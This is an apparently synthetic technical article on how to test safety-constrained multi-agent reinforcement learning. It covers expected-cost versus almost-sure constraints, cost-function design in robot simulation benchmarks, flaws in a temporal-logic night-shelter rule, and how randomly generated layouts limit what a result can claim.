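# Evaluation methods for safety-constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning

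## What a test of a safety-constrained team has to measure

In safety-constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn a shared task by trial and error while keeping to a safety rule. For example, robots that carry a load through a warehouse together should deliver it quickly without hitting anything. A test of the team has to cover both demands. The tester also has to decide how to define "without hitting anything" in numbers, and whether the result should describe one trained team or the method that trained it.

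An agent is a program that observes the state of its surroundings, called the environment, and picks an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick, which usually gives each available action a probability. In most research the environment is a simulator. After each step, the simulator computes the next state and a reward, a number the designer has defined to be high when the task goes well. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to an ending or a step limit, and the return is the sum of the episode's rewards. Researchers often multiply a reward $t$ steps into the episode by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

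The same policy can produce different episodes from the same start, because both the choice of action and the environment's response involve chance. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a policy's performance as its expected return, the average return over all the episodes it might generate. Testers can compute that average exactly only in small, fully known environments, so in practice they estimate it from a finite number of episodes.

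A training run starts from an arbitrary policy set by a random seed, then alternates between letting the agents act and adjusting the policy based on what happened. One run therefore produces a long sequence of policies. A checkpoint is a policy saved at some point during the run. For a team, the checkpoint holds one policy per agent, and together these form the joint policy.

### The constrained Markov game

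Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, wrote the learning problem down as a constrained Markov game, a model with nine components. Three of them are plain sets: $\mathcal{N}$ holds the agents, $\mathcal{S}$ the states and $\mathcal{A}$ the joint actions, each of which contains one action per agent. The function $p$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the joint action, and $\rho^0$ gives the probability of each starting state. $R$ is a single reward that the whole team shares, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The safety rule sits in the last two components, the costs $\mathbf{C}$ and their limits $\mathbf{c}$. Each agent $i$ has one or more cost functions $C^i_j$, which put a number on its unsafe behaviour separately from the reward, and each cost function has a limit $c^i_j$. The team's problem is then to find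 the joint policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t C^i_j(s_t, a^i_t)\Big] \le c^i_j \;\; \text{for every agent } i \text{ and cost } j.$$

The goal is to earn as much team reward as possible on average while keeping every agent's average cost within its limit. A joint policy that meets all the limits is called feasible.

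A team gains nothing under this objective by staying far below its limits. Of two feasible policies, the one with more reward is better, even if its cost is only just acceptable. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), for instance, two agents jointly control the legs of a simulated ant under a speed threshold. Their mean cost was 0.0 after 100,000 interactions and then grew as the policy used more of the permitted cost to gain reward, which is what an algorithm of this kind should do. Two older algorithms in the same comparison had costs near zero after a million interactions only because their ants had not yet learned to move fast, so a low cost alone is weak evidence that an algorithm works well.

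Some researchers give the team one cost instead of one per agent. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) uses a cost $c(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$ that depends on the joint action, with one budget $d$ per episode, as does *Co2PO* (2026). The choice can change whether a team passes, since two agents with expected costs of 9 and 0 meet a team budget of 10 but not a limit of 5 each.

Gu and colleagues also proved that an idealised version of their algorithm improves the reward and respects every limit at every step of training. The proof depends on bounding the change in the policy at every state, which they concede can be intractable, so their practical algorithms approximate the procedure. Testing is still needed to find out whether the approximation keeps to the limits.

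### Three meanings of "safe"

In the constrained Markov game, "safe" means that expected cost stays within a limit. Some researchers instead call a policy safe if it never violates a constraint, and others if it satisfies a temporal logic formula. A team can be safe by one of these definitions and unsafe by another.

Take two robots that have to pass each other in a corridor. The cost is 1 for each step in which they touch, the team's limit is 2 per episode, and there is no discounting. An episode lasts five steps, and the costs are

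$$0, \; 0, \; 1, \; 0, \; 0.$$

A joint policy that always produces this trajectory has an expected cost of 1 and is safe in the constrained-game sense. If the robots must never touch, however, the third step makes the same trajectory unsafe.

Expected cost also doesn't show how harm is distributed across episodes. Suppose that under another joint policy, the robots pass cleanly in four out of five episodes and jam together for all five steps of the other. The expected cost is again 1. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes several stricter formulations that distinguish these two policies. One requires the total cost to stay within the limit with probability 1 (almost surely), a condition that *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also describes as stricter than the usual one. The policy that always touches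 once meets this condition, but the one that sometimes jams doesn't, because its bad episodes have a cost of 5.

A constraint that must hold at every step is stricter still. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the example of a robot arm that can be irreversibly damaged if its motors exceed their torque limit even once. An average is a poor measure of safety in such cases. It seems more reasonable for wear, energy use or brief speeding, where harm accumulates. However, Wachi and colleagues point out that policies under almost-sure constraints usually earn less reward.

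There is a bridge between the two notions. If the cost counts violating steps without discounting, then

$$\Pr(\text{at least one violation}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of violating steps}].$$

An expected-cost limit of 0.05 therefore guarantees that at most 5% of episodes contain a violation. A limit of 2 gives no such guarantee, since a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. A low probability of violation does not guarantee a low expected cost, as *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes explicit. A team that jams for 50 steps in one episode out of a hundred has an expected cost of 0.5, ten times the 0.05 limit, though 99% of its episodes are clean. Discounting weakens the guarantee further, because with $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision 200 steps into the episode counts as only about 0.13 of a collision.

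Temporal logic is a notation for rules about order and duration. It adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to "and", "or" and "not". The formula "always not touching" restates the zero-violation rule, but the notation can also express "robot B stays out of the corridor until robot A has left it". If both robots enter together and don't touch, they break this rule even though their collision cost is zero. Similarly, if a team must be in a shelter by nightfall, a collision count doesn't measure whether it got there in time.

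Researchers also define satisfying a formula differently. For Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a joint policy satisfies the safety formula only if every execution it could generate does so. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) instead describes learners that try to maximize the probability of satisfaction. Zheng and colleagues grade each trajectory by its margin, for example the smallest distance between a load and an obstacle during the episode, which turns negative on a violation. They then penalize the episode for its deepest violation. A long violation therefore gets the same penalty as a brief one of equal depth, whereas a count of violating steps would be much higher for the long one.

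### What several agents add

When there is only one agent, its costs depend on its own actions and the environment. In a team, each agent's costs also depend on what the others do. The only action in Gu and colleagues' cost function for agent $i$ is its own, but all the agents' actions affect the next state, which affects everyone's later costs. They give the example of a car that crosses on a red light. The other cars may be in no immediate danger of hitting a pedestrian, but the resulting traffic can soon create hazards for them.

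Sometimes there is no sensible way to divide the blame among the agents. Zheng and colleagues describe three robots carrying a rigid load towards an obstacle. To steer the load round it, one robot has to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward. If the load hits the obstacle and the training algorithm penalises all three equally, their corrections conflict and the robots end in deadlock. Reporting a separate collision count for each robot has a similar problem, because the load hit the obstacle while the whole team was moving it.

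Testing each agent separately cannot establish that a team is safe when safety depends on the agents' combined actions. Adalat and colleagues open with a simple example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. If both agents always play 1, a tester who pairs each of them with a partner that always plays 0 will see no violations, yet together the two agents violate the rule at every step. Forbidding each agent any action that might be unsafe with some partner would prevent this, but it would leave only the pair (0, 0), and in the example the team gets a higher reward from (1, 0), which is also safe.

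Teammates also change while they learn. This is commonly called the moving target problem, a name *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) also uses: as one agent updates its policy, the best response of the others shifts. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy stays the same. The same reasoning applies to cost. In the two-agent game, suppose agent 1 always plays 1 and an episode lasts ten steps. While agent 2 always plays 0, the expected number of violations is zero. If further training leads agent 2 to play 1 with probability 0.3, the expected number rises to three, even though agent 1 hasn't changed.

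A cost figure from the middle of training describes only the agents' joint policy at that moment. Combining one agent's policy from an early checkpoint with its partner's from a late one creates a new joint policy, which needs a separate test.

### Testing an algorithm and testing a policy

Claiming that a method is safe is different from claiming that a particular team is safe. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) drew this distinction by separating evaluation during training, which measures how results vary over time and between runs, from evaluation after learning, which measures how a fixed policy's results vary between episodes.

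A claim about an algorithm covers all the training runs it might produce, so the sample size is the number of runs. Ten thousand episodes with one trained team still give a sample size of one. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that identically configured agents often differ significantly in performance, and that researchers tend to report only the uncertainty of the mean. This practice can hide unsafe teams. If nine runs produce teams with an expected cost of 0 and a tenth produces a team with a cost of 15, the mean is 1.5. The algorithm appears to satisfy a limit of 2, even though one team in ten far exceeds it.

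*SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, found no discussion of multiple training runs in 38 of 66 papers, and a proper analysis of the variation in only 22. Researchers in safe multi-agent learning may have better habits than those in this neighbouring field, but they face the same temptation to skip this work. Running several seeds helps only if the researcher reports them all, and *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reminds readers that the seed is not a setting to tune.

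A test should record costs throughout each training run, because a team that ends within its cost limit may have exceeded it earlier. Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that aim for safety only once learning has converged from those that also try to guarantee it during training. The difference matters a great deal if the learning takes place on real machines. With the two-agent ant, the mean cost rose above its limit between 700,000 and 900,000 interactions and then fell back below it. A researcher who stopped at 800,000 would have had a team that was over the limit, and one who checked only the final cost would have missed the violation.

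A claim about one checkpoint requires freezing the policy and testing it on many episodes that were not used to select it. In the pole-balancing experiments of *NFQ2.0* (2025), the policy that scored best in a single evaluation during training was not necessarily the best policy, because it may just have had an easy start. Reusing the selection episodes to measure the checkpoint can therefore overstate its performance.

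No number of clean episodes can prove that the checkpoint never commits a violation, though a single violation disproves it. Adalat and colleagues instead get their guarantee by using a finite model of the environment to compute which actions could lead to a violation, then blocking those actions. This guarantee depends on how accurate the model is.

Finally, someone may want to claim that a checkpoint is safe in a class of environments, such as warehouses of a certain size, and not just in the one where it trained. Echevarrieta and colleagues define a policy's performance as $f(\pi; \mathcal{E})$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the environment, and drop $\mathcal{E}$ once the environment is fixed. Testing the broader claim requires a sample of environments. A thousand episodes in one warehouse, even with a thousand different starting positions, test the policy only in that warehouse. *The Formalism-Implementation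 Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends that researchers state explicitly which environments they used for training and which for evaluation, and that the two sets ideally not overlap.

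## Writing the safety rule into the environment

A simulator detects only the violations that its designer has written code for, so a rule such as "Don't hit anything" has to become a function that computes a numerical cost from the simulator's state after each step. The designer decides which events are unsafe, how large the cost is, whether it belongs to one agent or to the team, whether the episode continues after a violation, and where to set the limit. Changing any of these choices can turn a pass into a fail for the same joint policy.

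### Which event is unsafe

Alongside their algorithms, Gu and colleagues published Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a set of test tasks built on the physics simulator MuJoCo. In the ant tasks, a legged robot runs down a corridor, and its cost at step $t$ is

$$c_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } 0.2 \le z_{t+1} \le 1.0 \text{ and } |x_{t+1} - x_{\text{wall}}| \ge 1.8, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

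where $z$ is the height of the robot's torso and $x$ its position relative to the walls, both in metres. The environment charges 1 for every step that the robot spends less than 1.8 m from a wall or toppled over. One of the corridors is 9 m wide, which leaves a safe strip of 5.4 m down the middle.

Gu and colleagues describe the height condition as toppling over, but the code only checks whether the torso is between 0.2 and 1.0 m high. It therefore treats an ant that leaps to 1.1 m the same as one that has collapsed.

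The function also combines two different hazards into one cost. A cost of 40 might mean 40 steps too close to a wall or 40 steps lying on the ground. Toppling stops the ant from running, so even an algorithm that ignores safety has an incentive to avoid it, whereas running near a wall needn't slow the ant down. If a new algorithm halves the cost, it may just have learned to keep the ant upright, and a tester can find out only by logging the two events separately.

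In the same suite's half-cheetah task, a running robot shares a corridor with moving bombs and incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends within 9 m of a bomb. The corridor walls restrict its movement but add no cost. In a companion suite of robot-arm tasks, the gripper must lift an object without coming within 2 cm of the table.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) has a longer list of hazards, including pillars, fragile vases, moving objects and dangerous areas on the floor. It also has boundary walls that incur a cost when the agent crosses from the safe side to the outside. The total cost depends on whether the rule counts each crossing or each step spent outside. An agent that leaves once and stays out for 500 steps accumulates a cost of 1 under the first rule and 500 under the second.

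An object that looks dangerous may not be part of the safety rule. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation describes a *multi goal* task in which robots drive to targets of their own colour. Level 1 includes a vase, but the vase doesn't contribute to the cost. Level 0 has no costs, so every policy counts as safe there, even one that drives a robot into its teammate.

### Whose cost it is

The constrained Markov game gives each agent its own cost functions, but the ant's cost function depends on its torso and not on any particular agent. In practice this is a team cost, because all the agents that drive the ant receive the same cost at the same time, whichever leg caused the problem.

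The cost at step $t$ depends on the torso's position at step $t+1$, after every agent has acted, but under the formal definition an agent's cost can depend only on the current state and that agent's own action. A designer can remove this mismatch by assigning the cost one step later, as a function of the state alone.

With separate robots, the choice between individual and team costs changes the totals. Suppose two robots touch for six steps. If each robot receives a cost of 1 per step, each has a total of 6. A team cost that counts colliding steps is also 6, but adding the two individual costs gives 12. With a limit of 10, the same behaviour passes on the first two measures and fails on the third. Individual costs also penalise a parked robot when its teammate drives into it.

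### How large the cost is

A constant cost of 1 per step measures how long a violation lasts but not how bad it is. An ant 1.7 m from the wall incurs the same cost as one pressed against it. The total is easy to interpret because it counts the steps in violation, but ten steps slightly inside the margin add ten times as much to it as a hard crash that lasts one step.

A graded cost can capture severity, but it also changes the rule. For their speed constraint, Ji and colleagues describe the cost as the Euclidean norm of the robot's velocity, $\sqrt{v_x^2 + v_y^2}$, which is its speed, but the suite's documentation refers to speed thresholds. If a robot moves at 1.9 m/s for 1,000 steps and the threshold is 2 m/s, a cost of 1 for each step over the threshold adds up to 0, while a cost equal to the speed adds up to 1,900. Anyone who reimplements such a task should check the code before comparing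 costs with published ones.

### Whether a violation ends the episode

In gym-collision-avoidance, an open-source simulator for several robots that each have a destination, an episode ends when the robots reach their destinations, collide or run out of time. If the first collision always ends the episode, no episode can contain more than one, so the expected number of collisions per episode equals the probability of a collision. With a cost of 1 per collision, a limit on expected cost is therefore a limit on that probability.

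Letting an episode continue after a safety violation can produce a very different cost from ending it there. If an ant topples at step 100 of a 1,000-step episode and can't get up, it accumulates a cost of about 900 if the simulation continues, but only 1 if the simulation stops when it falls. With a cost limit of 10, the same policy fails in the first environment and passes in the second.

Ending the episode after a crash can also give the agents a reason to crash. Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of −1 for each step until it arrives, and it is 200 steps from its destination. Completing the delivery earns −200, while crashing immediately ends the episode with −1, so crashing is the better policy for a learner trained only on reward. The designer can remove this incentive with a crash penalty larger than the number of steps a crash could save. A separate cost limit helps only if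 it is strict enough. If each crash adds one unit of cost, a limit of 2 would allow the robot to crash in every episode.

### Where the limit lies

Gu and colleagues ran MACPO, one of their two algorithms, with limits of 0.2 for the ant, 1 for a larger ant-like robot and 5 for the half-cheetah. They raised the limit to 10 for the larger robot in a harder corridor with angled walls, and used 30 for a task in which two robot arms fit a peg into a hole. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps in the running tasks and 2,000 in the arm tasks.

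It is tempting to read a limit of 10 as ten unsafe steps out of 1,000. That reading is right only if costs aren't discounted. The constraint in Gu and colleagues' definition does discount them, and their experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$. If a policy violates the rule on a fraction $r$ of all steps, spread evenly over the episode, its expected discounted cost is

$$r \sum_{t=0}^{999} 0.99^t \approx 100\,r.$$

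This equals 10 when $r = 0.1$, which corresponds to 100 unsafe steps per episode. The same limit can therefore be ten times looser than it looks, so a paper should state which kind of total it compares with the limit.

The speed tasks require a threshold, which defines what counts as speeding, and a cost limit, which defines how much speeding the team may do. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Multi-Agent* page explains that a robot's body can be divided among agents in various ways, but that the developers established thresholds by experiment for only eight typical combinations. A researcher who uses another division needs to run new experiments, because agents that control the body differently may learn to run faster or slower. A threshold borrowed from another division could be too high for the agents to exceed, or so low that they can barely stay under it.

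A limit on average cost also can't be checked from a single video. Gu and colleagues' code repository has a clip, labelled unsafe, of their second algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, in the corridor with angled walls. The project page for the journal version, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Control* (2023), has a clip of the same algorithm on the same task labelled safe, and both labels could be right.

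### Body parts and separate robots

The agents in the running tasks are parts of one robot. In the 2x4 version, for example, two agents each control four of the ant's joints. They have to coordinate, because one agent can push the body towards a wall while the other pushes it away. But because they share a body, they can't collide with each other, take turns at a doorway or wait for a teammate to pass.

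This is still reasonable to test. Gu and colleagues have in mind modular robots, which people can assemble from parts for different jobs, and they point out that joints may lose contact with one another when communication fails. One controller per body part is the natural set-up for such robots. A low cost on the ant is evidence that several controllers can keep one body safe, but we can infer very little from it about robots in a warehouse.

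| Task | Who the agents are | What costs something | Can it test collisions between agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo) | Parts of one robot | Being near a wall; toppling | No |
| Half-cheetah (same suite) | Parts of one robot | Being near a moving bomb | No |
| Two-arm peg-in-hole (companion suite) | Joints of two arms | The peg entering a forbidden area | Only contact around the hole |
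| Multi-agent velocity (Safety-Gymnasium) | Parts of one robot | Moving too fast | No |
| MultiGoal, level 1 (Safety-Gymnasium) | Separate robots | Collisions; dangerous floor areas | Yes |

The peg-in-hole task is an intermediate case. One arm holds the peg and the other holds the piece with the hole, so if each agent controls an arm, a misplaced peg is a harmful contact between two agents' bodies. However, the cost function covers only the peg and the area around the hole, so a collision between the arms' elbows would add no cost.

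Even when a task uses two separate machines, one agent may be able to follow or break the safety rule alone. In the journal version's handover task, one robotic hand passes an object to another, but the safety rule limits the range of motion of a single finger on the first hand. That rule matters for hardware that can break, and Safety-Gymnasium's documentation similarly states that excessive control of its own robotic hands can cause significant damage in practice.

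MultiGoal is the clearest test of how robots handle traffic. Each robot has its own target, and the environment places the robots and objects at random, with uniformly random orientations. The robots' routes can cross, so they may need to give way. Even here, the total cost includes both collisions and entering dangerous areas of the floor, so a tester who wants to make a claim about collisions needs to count them separately.

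### The shelter task

All of these environments express safety as a running count, but the shelter task uses temporal logic. It began as a single-agent task in the third experiment of *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018), where LTL stands for linear temporal logic. In a grid world modelled on the game Minecraft, the agent collects materials such as wood and grass and takes them to places such as a toolshed or a workbench to make things. One of the ten tasks is to make a bed, for which the agent has to take wood to the toolshed, collect grass, and then use the workbench.

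The first two experiments have no safety rule. For the third, Toro Icarte and colleagues added a clock and required the agent to be in a shelter at night, to avoid zombies. Breaking this rule makes the task's formula permanently false, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for that attempt instead of the 1 it would have earned by finishing.

León and Belardinelli (2020), in *Extended Markov Games to Learn Multiple Tasks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put two agents into this world. They mention safety constraints as a motivation for using temporal logic, but their experiments cover only the tasks without the night rule. Their list of detectable events includes being at the shelter but has no entry for night. The two agents can't occupy the same place, so they can block each other, which slows them down but is not a violation. The results show that agents can learn to share work in this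 grid world, but provide no evidence about safety.

*Guiding Multi-agent Multi-task Reinforcement Learning by a Hierarchical Framework* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2024) is the first of the three studies to combine a team with the night-time shelter rule. Its algorithm, MHLRS, gives each of two agents a high-level controller that chooses subgoals and a low-level controller that chooses moves. Liu and colleagues tested MHLRS on ten tasks with the shelter rule, using both random and deliberately difficult layouts.

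### What the shelter formula requires

The rule starts from a simple implication, night → shelter, which is false only when it is night and the agent is outside. The 2018 version then uses the operator "until", written $U$. The formula $A\,U\,B$ is true if $B$ holds at some step and $A$ holds at every step before it. Wherever a task formula contained "eventually $\varphi$", Toro Icarte and colleagues replaced it with

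$$(\text{night} \rightarrow \text{shelter}) \; U \; \big(\varphi \wedge (\text{night} \rightarrow \text{shelter})\big),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". The agent has to obey the night rule at every step before it achieves $\varphi$, and also at the step when it achieves it. They made the replacement at every stage of the task, so the rule covers the trip to the tree, the trip to the toolshed and everything else up to the last required event.

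After that, the formula requires nothing. Suppose the agent finishes the bed at 8 pm and is still outside when night falls an hour later. The formula is already true, and a later zombie attack can't make it false. The episode ends when the task is complete, so the agent never experiences this situation in training. Its behaviour there is accidental, and it may walk to the shelter or stand in a field all night.

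No finite number of steps can confirm "always night → shelter", because the agent might still break the rule later. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore restricted themselves to co-safe formulas, whose truth a finite sequence of steps can establish. For finite episodes, León and Belardinelli introduce a proposition, Last, that is true only at the final step, and rewrite "always $A$" as $A\,U\,(\text{Last} \wedge A)$, which can be confirmed when the episode ends. Translated this way, the night rule covers the whole episode, including the time after the task is done, but a tester would have to let episodes continue past that point.

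The formula in the 2024 paper looks similar but is much weaker. Liu and colleagues put a single "until" around the whole task and left the "eventually" operators inside it:

$$(\text{night} \rightarrow \text{shelter}) \; U \; \big((\text{eventually, the task's steps}) \wedge (\text{night} \rightarrow \text{shelter})\big).$$

If an episode begins in daylight and the team later completes the task, "eventually, the task's steps" is true at the first step because the steps happen later. The implication is also true at that step because it isn't night. The right-hand side of the "until" therefore holds immediately, so the left-hand side never has to hold. For any episode that starts in daylight, the formula is true exactly when the team completes the task, and the night rule has no effect.

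The difference is easiest to see with three possible episodes.

| Episode (starting in daylight) | Task done and rule always obeyed | 2018 formula | 2024 formula as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelters every night, completes the task | True | True | True |
| Completes the task by day, then spends the night outside | False | True | True |
| Spends a night outside, then completes the task | False | False | True |

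Liu and colleagues explain in words that being outside the shelter at night falsifies the formula and gives the agent a reward of −1. Their program may well enforce this with a separate check. If so, the experiment tested the rule they describe, and only the printed formula is wrong. Anyone who generated the rule from that formula would still get a different task with no night rule.

A team raises another question that the formula leaves open. It has one proposition for being at the shelter and two agents. For collecting wood, it makes sense for the proposition to be true when either agent does it. If the same convention applies to the shelter, one agent can sit inside while the other works all night. A rule that protects both agents needs two propositions:

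$$\text{night} \rightarrow (\text{shelter}_1 \wedge \text{shelter}_2).$$

The penalty for breaking the rule can also be too weak. In the 2018 version, an agent that breaks it gets a reward of 0 and no further penalty. Rewards are discounted by 0.9 per step, so finishing 20 steps later multiplies the reward by $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. If moves in the grid sometimes failed, an agent that maximised this reward would choose a faster plan with a 13% chance of finishing before dark over a safe one that took 20 steps longer and always worked. It would be caught outside 87% of the time. A constraint on the probability of violation would rule out the faster plan.

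### When night falls

A well-written rule has no effect if the situation it covers never occurs. In 2018, each step advanced the clock by one hour, episodes began at noon, and night lasted from 9 pm to 5 am, so the first night began after 9 steps and lasted 8. An agent that worked for 100 steps would encounter four nights.

Nine steps isn't much for an agent that has to visit several places in a grid world. Suppose the four trips needed to make a bed take 4, 5, 3 and 4 steps. An agent that ignores the rule finishes after 16 steps, at 4 am, having been outside since 9 pm. A safe agent might instead collect the wood, walk 3 steps to the shelter and arrive there at step 7. It can be outside again from step 17, at 5 am. If the remaining trips take 12 steps from the shelter, it finishes at step 28, so the rule changes the best plan and lengthens it from 16 steps to 28.

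Toro Icarte and colleagues' training procedure gives indirect evidence that the night rule made a difference. The agent normally moved on to the next task once it succeeded in 90% of attempts, but the researchers lowered this threshold to 50% for tasks with the night rule, which they found considerably harder. They also added the number of hours until sunset to the agent's observations, because otherwise it would have had no information about when to head for the shelter.

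In the 2024 version, ten steps make an hour. Liu and colleagues write that training begins at sunrise, 5 am, and ends at sunset, 9 pm, which is 160 steps. The bed-making agent from the example would finish its 16 steps at 6:36 am, more than 14 hours before sunset.

It is unclear whether episodes continued after sunset. If they ended at 9 pm, it was never night during an episode, so the shelter rule was always satisfied and the clock would only have set a deadline of 160 steps. If episodes continued, the rule applied to any team still working at step 160. With the 300-step limit that León and Belardinelli used, for example, night would have lasted from step 160 to step 239. But mostly slow or unsuccessful teams would have reached night, unless the layouts were so large that even a good team needed more than 160 steps.

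The rewards don't settle the question. With the rule, the average reward of MHLRS fell sharply, but those of the three comparison algorithms rose. A deadline alone could also explain the drop. Liu and colleagues describe the agents' input as distances to objects and don't mention the time of day, so if night did fall, the agents may not have been able to anticipate it. Counting the steps each team spent in darkness would settle most of this.

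### Checking that the rule matters and can be met

A designer can catch most of these problems before testing any safety algorithm.

The first check is to train a team without enforcing the safety rule and measure how often the team breaks it. If the team's cost is already within the limit, the test can't distinguish a safe algorithm from one that ignores safety. Gu and colleagues ran this comparison with three algorithms that ignore costs (IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO), and all three violated the constraints by a large margin.

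This means little unless the unconstrained team is good at the task, because a clumsy team may break the rule by accident and gain nothing from it. On the ant tasks, MAPPO-Lagrangian obeyed the rule and still earned more reward than the unconstrained MAPPO, so MAPPO's violations were evidently not necessary for a high reward. HAPPO is the more useful comparison, because no safe algorithm earned more than it did on any task. That is consistent with the rule limiting reward, though differences between the algorithms could also explain the gap. In the shelter task, a designer can avoid this uncertainty by computing the fewest steps needed to finish each task without the rule. If that number is below 9 on the 2018 clock, or below 160 on the 2024 clock, the best unconstrained plan finishes before night.

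Next, the designer should show that some policy can complete the task within the rule. One successful example is enough, and it can come from a hand-written plan. If every learning algorithm fails, the task may be impossible or the algorithms may be poor. In a small grid world, a computer can answer the question exactly by searching every combination of position, time of day and progress through the task. With 400 cells, 24 hours and ten stages of progress, there are 96,000 combinations for one agent and about 38 million for two, which is still manageable.

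Such a search would find some layouts that no algorithm can solve. On the 2018 clock, an agent that starts more than 9 steps from the shelter can't reach it by nightfall, so it fails unless it finishes the whole task first. If two agents can't share a cell and the shelter is only one cell, they can't both be inside, so failing there every night isn't the team's fault.

Finally, the designer should test a team that does nothing. An ant that stands still in the middle of the corridor has a cost of 0, and so does a speed-limited robot that never moves. If the reward includes a bonus for staying upright, as in some locomotion tasks, the motionless ant may also get a respectable return. Standing still is a less reliable way to avoid cost in the half-cheetah task, because a moving bomb can come within 9 m of a motionless robot.

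In the shelter task, an agent that stays in the shelter always obeys the night rule but makes nothing. The 2018 reward gives it 0, the same as an agent caught outside. The 2024 reward gives −1 both for failing a task and for breaking the rule. Neither version rewards idleness, which is good, but a low reward in either could come from a reckless team or one that never leaves the shelter.

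## Testing on randomly generated layouts

Testers who want to make a claim about warehouses in general usually use a program to generate a sample of layouts with randomly placed shelves, obstacles and starting positions.

### The generator sets the scope of the claim

Such a program, called a layout generator, takes a random seed and returns a layout. Some layouts come up more often than others and some never come up at all, so the program defines a probability distribution $D$ over layouts. If $v(\pi, \ell)$ is the probability that joint policy $\pi$ commits a violation during an episode on layout $\ell$, then a test on random layouts estimates

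$$V_D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\ell \sim D}\big[v(\pi, \ell)\big].$$

A different generator means a different $D$, and possibly a very different violation rate for the same policy.

Readers therefore learn very little from the word "random". On the 2018 clock of the shelter task, an agent has 9 steps before the first night. Suppose a generator places the agent and the shelter in two different cells of an empty grid, with every pair of cells equally likely. The agent starts within 9 steps of the shelter in 80% of layouts on a 10 × 10 grid, but in only 32% on a 20 × 20 grid. The same policy could look reliable on the small grid and reckless on the large one, though a paper could truthfully describe both sets as random maps.

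A generator can also leave out the situations that matter most. If it scatters single obstacles over an open floor, it will almost never produce a long wall with one gap. A team of agents could succeed on ten thousand of these layouts without having to take turns at a doorway. Real warehouses also usually have aisles, so a good result on scattered obstacles may not predict much about how the team would perform in one.

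### What to publish

The best description of a generator is its code, because a written summary nearly always omits something. Readers also need the ranges it draws from, such as the grid size, the number of each kind of object, any minimum distances between objects, and the possible starting positions and times of day.

It is worth publishing separate seeds for layouts, training and test episodes. If one seed controls both the layout and the training run, a researcher who sees a bad result can't tell whether the layout was difficult or the training went wrong. Updating a random-number library can also change the layout a seed produces, so for small environments it is safer to publish the layouts themselves as files.

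Some layouts will be impossible to solve, and most researchers will want to discard them. This is reasonable, but it changes the distribution of test layouts. If 20% of a generator's layouts are unsolvable and a team of agents succeeds on 60% of all layouts, discarding the unsolvable ones raises its success rate to 75%, even though the agents haven't improved. A paper should state its rule for discarding layouts and how many it discarded.

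The rule also has to reject only the layouts that can't be solved safely, and all of them. A planner with a ten-second limit will reject some layouts that are solvable but difficult. Using an existing learning algorithm to decide is worse, because it removes exactly the layouts on which a better algorithm could show an advantage. In the shelter task, the planner also has to account for the night rule and both agents, or it will keep layouts that no safe team can solve. On the 20 × 20 grid, a correct rule might reject up to 68% of draws, in which case it affects which layouts are tested at least as much as the generator does.

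Toro Icarte and colleagues stated the number of random maps and released their source code, where readers can look for the remaining details. Liu and colleagues say in their experimental set-up that the raw materials and agents start in random places, but they don't give the number of random maps, the ranges or the seeds there. Without these details, another researcher can run a similar experiment but can't draw new layouts from the same distribution.

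### Layouts seen and unseen in training

Researchers use the phrase "random layouts" for two different experiments. In one, they train and test a policy on the same randomly generated layout. In the other, they train it on some layouts and test it on different ones, called held-out layouts. Only the second experiment measures whether the policy transfers to new layouts.

The shelter task uses the same layout for training and testing. In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues generated five random maps, chose five more for their difficulty, and trained each algorithm three times on each map. Every 100 training steps, they tested the current policy on all ten tasks in its training map. Liu and colleagues kept this design, including the three runs per map, for their team version.

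The design measures how quickly and how well an algorithm learns on a typical layout. That may be all a user needs if the robots will train in the building where they will work. But the results provide no evidence that a policy trained on one map would finish even one task on another.

A policy that is optimal on its training map could perform very poorly on a new one. Toro Icarte and colleagues gave the agent its distance from every object as input. If these distances don't include directions, the full list will usually identify the agent's cell on a familiar map, so the network can learn which way to move from each cell. On a new map, knowing that a tree is four steps away isn't enough to determine whether to go left or right.

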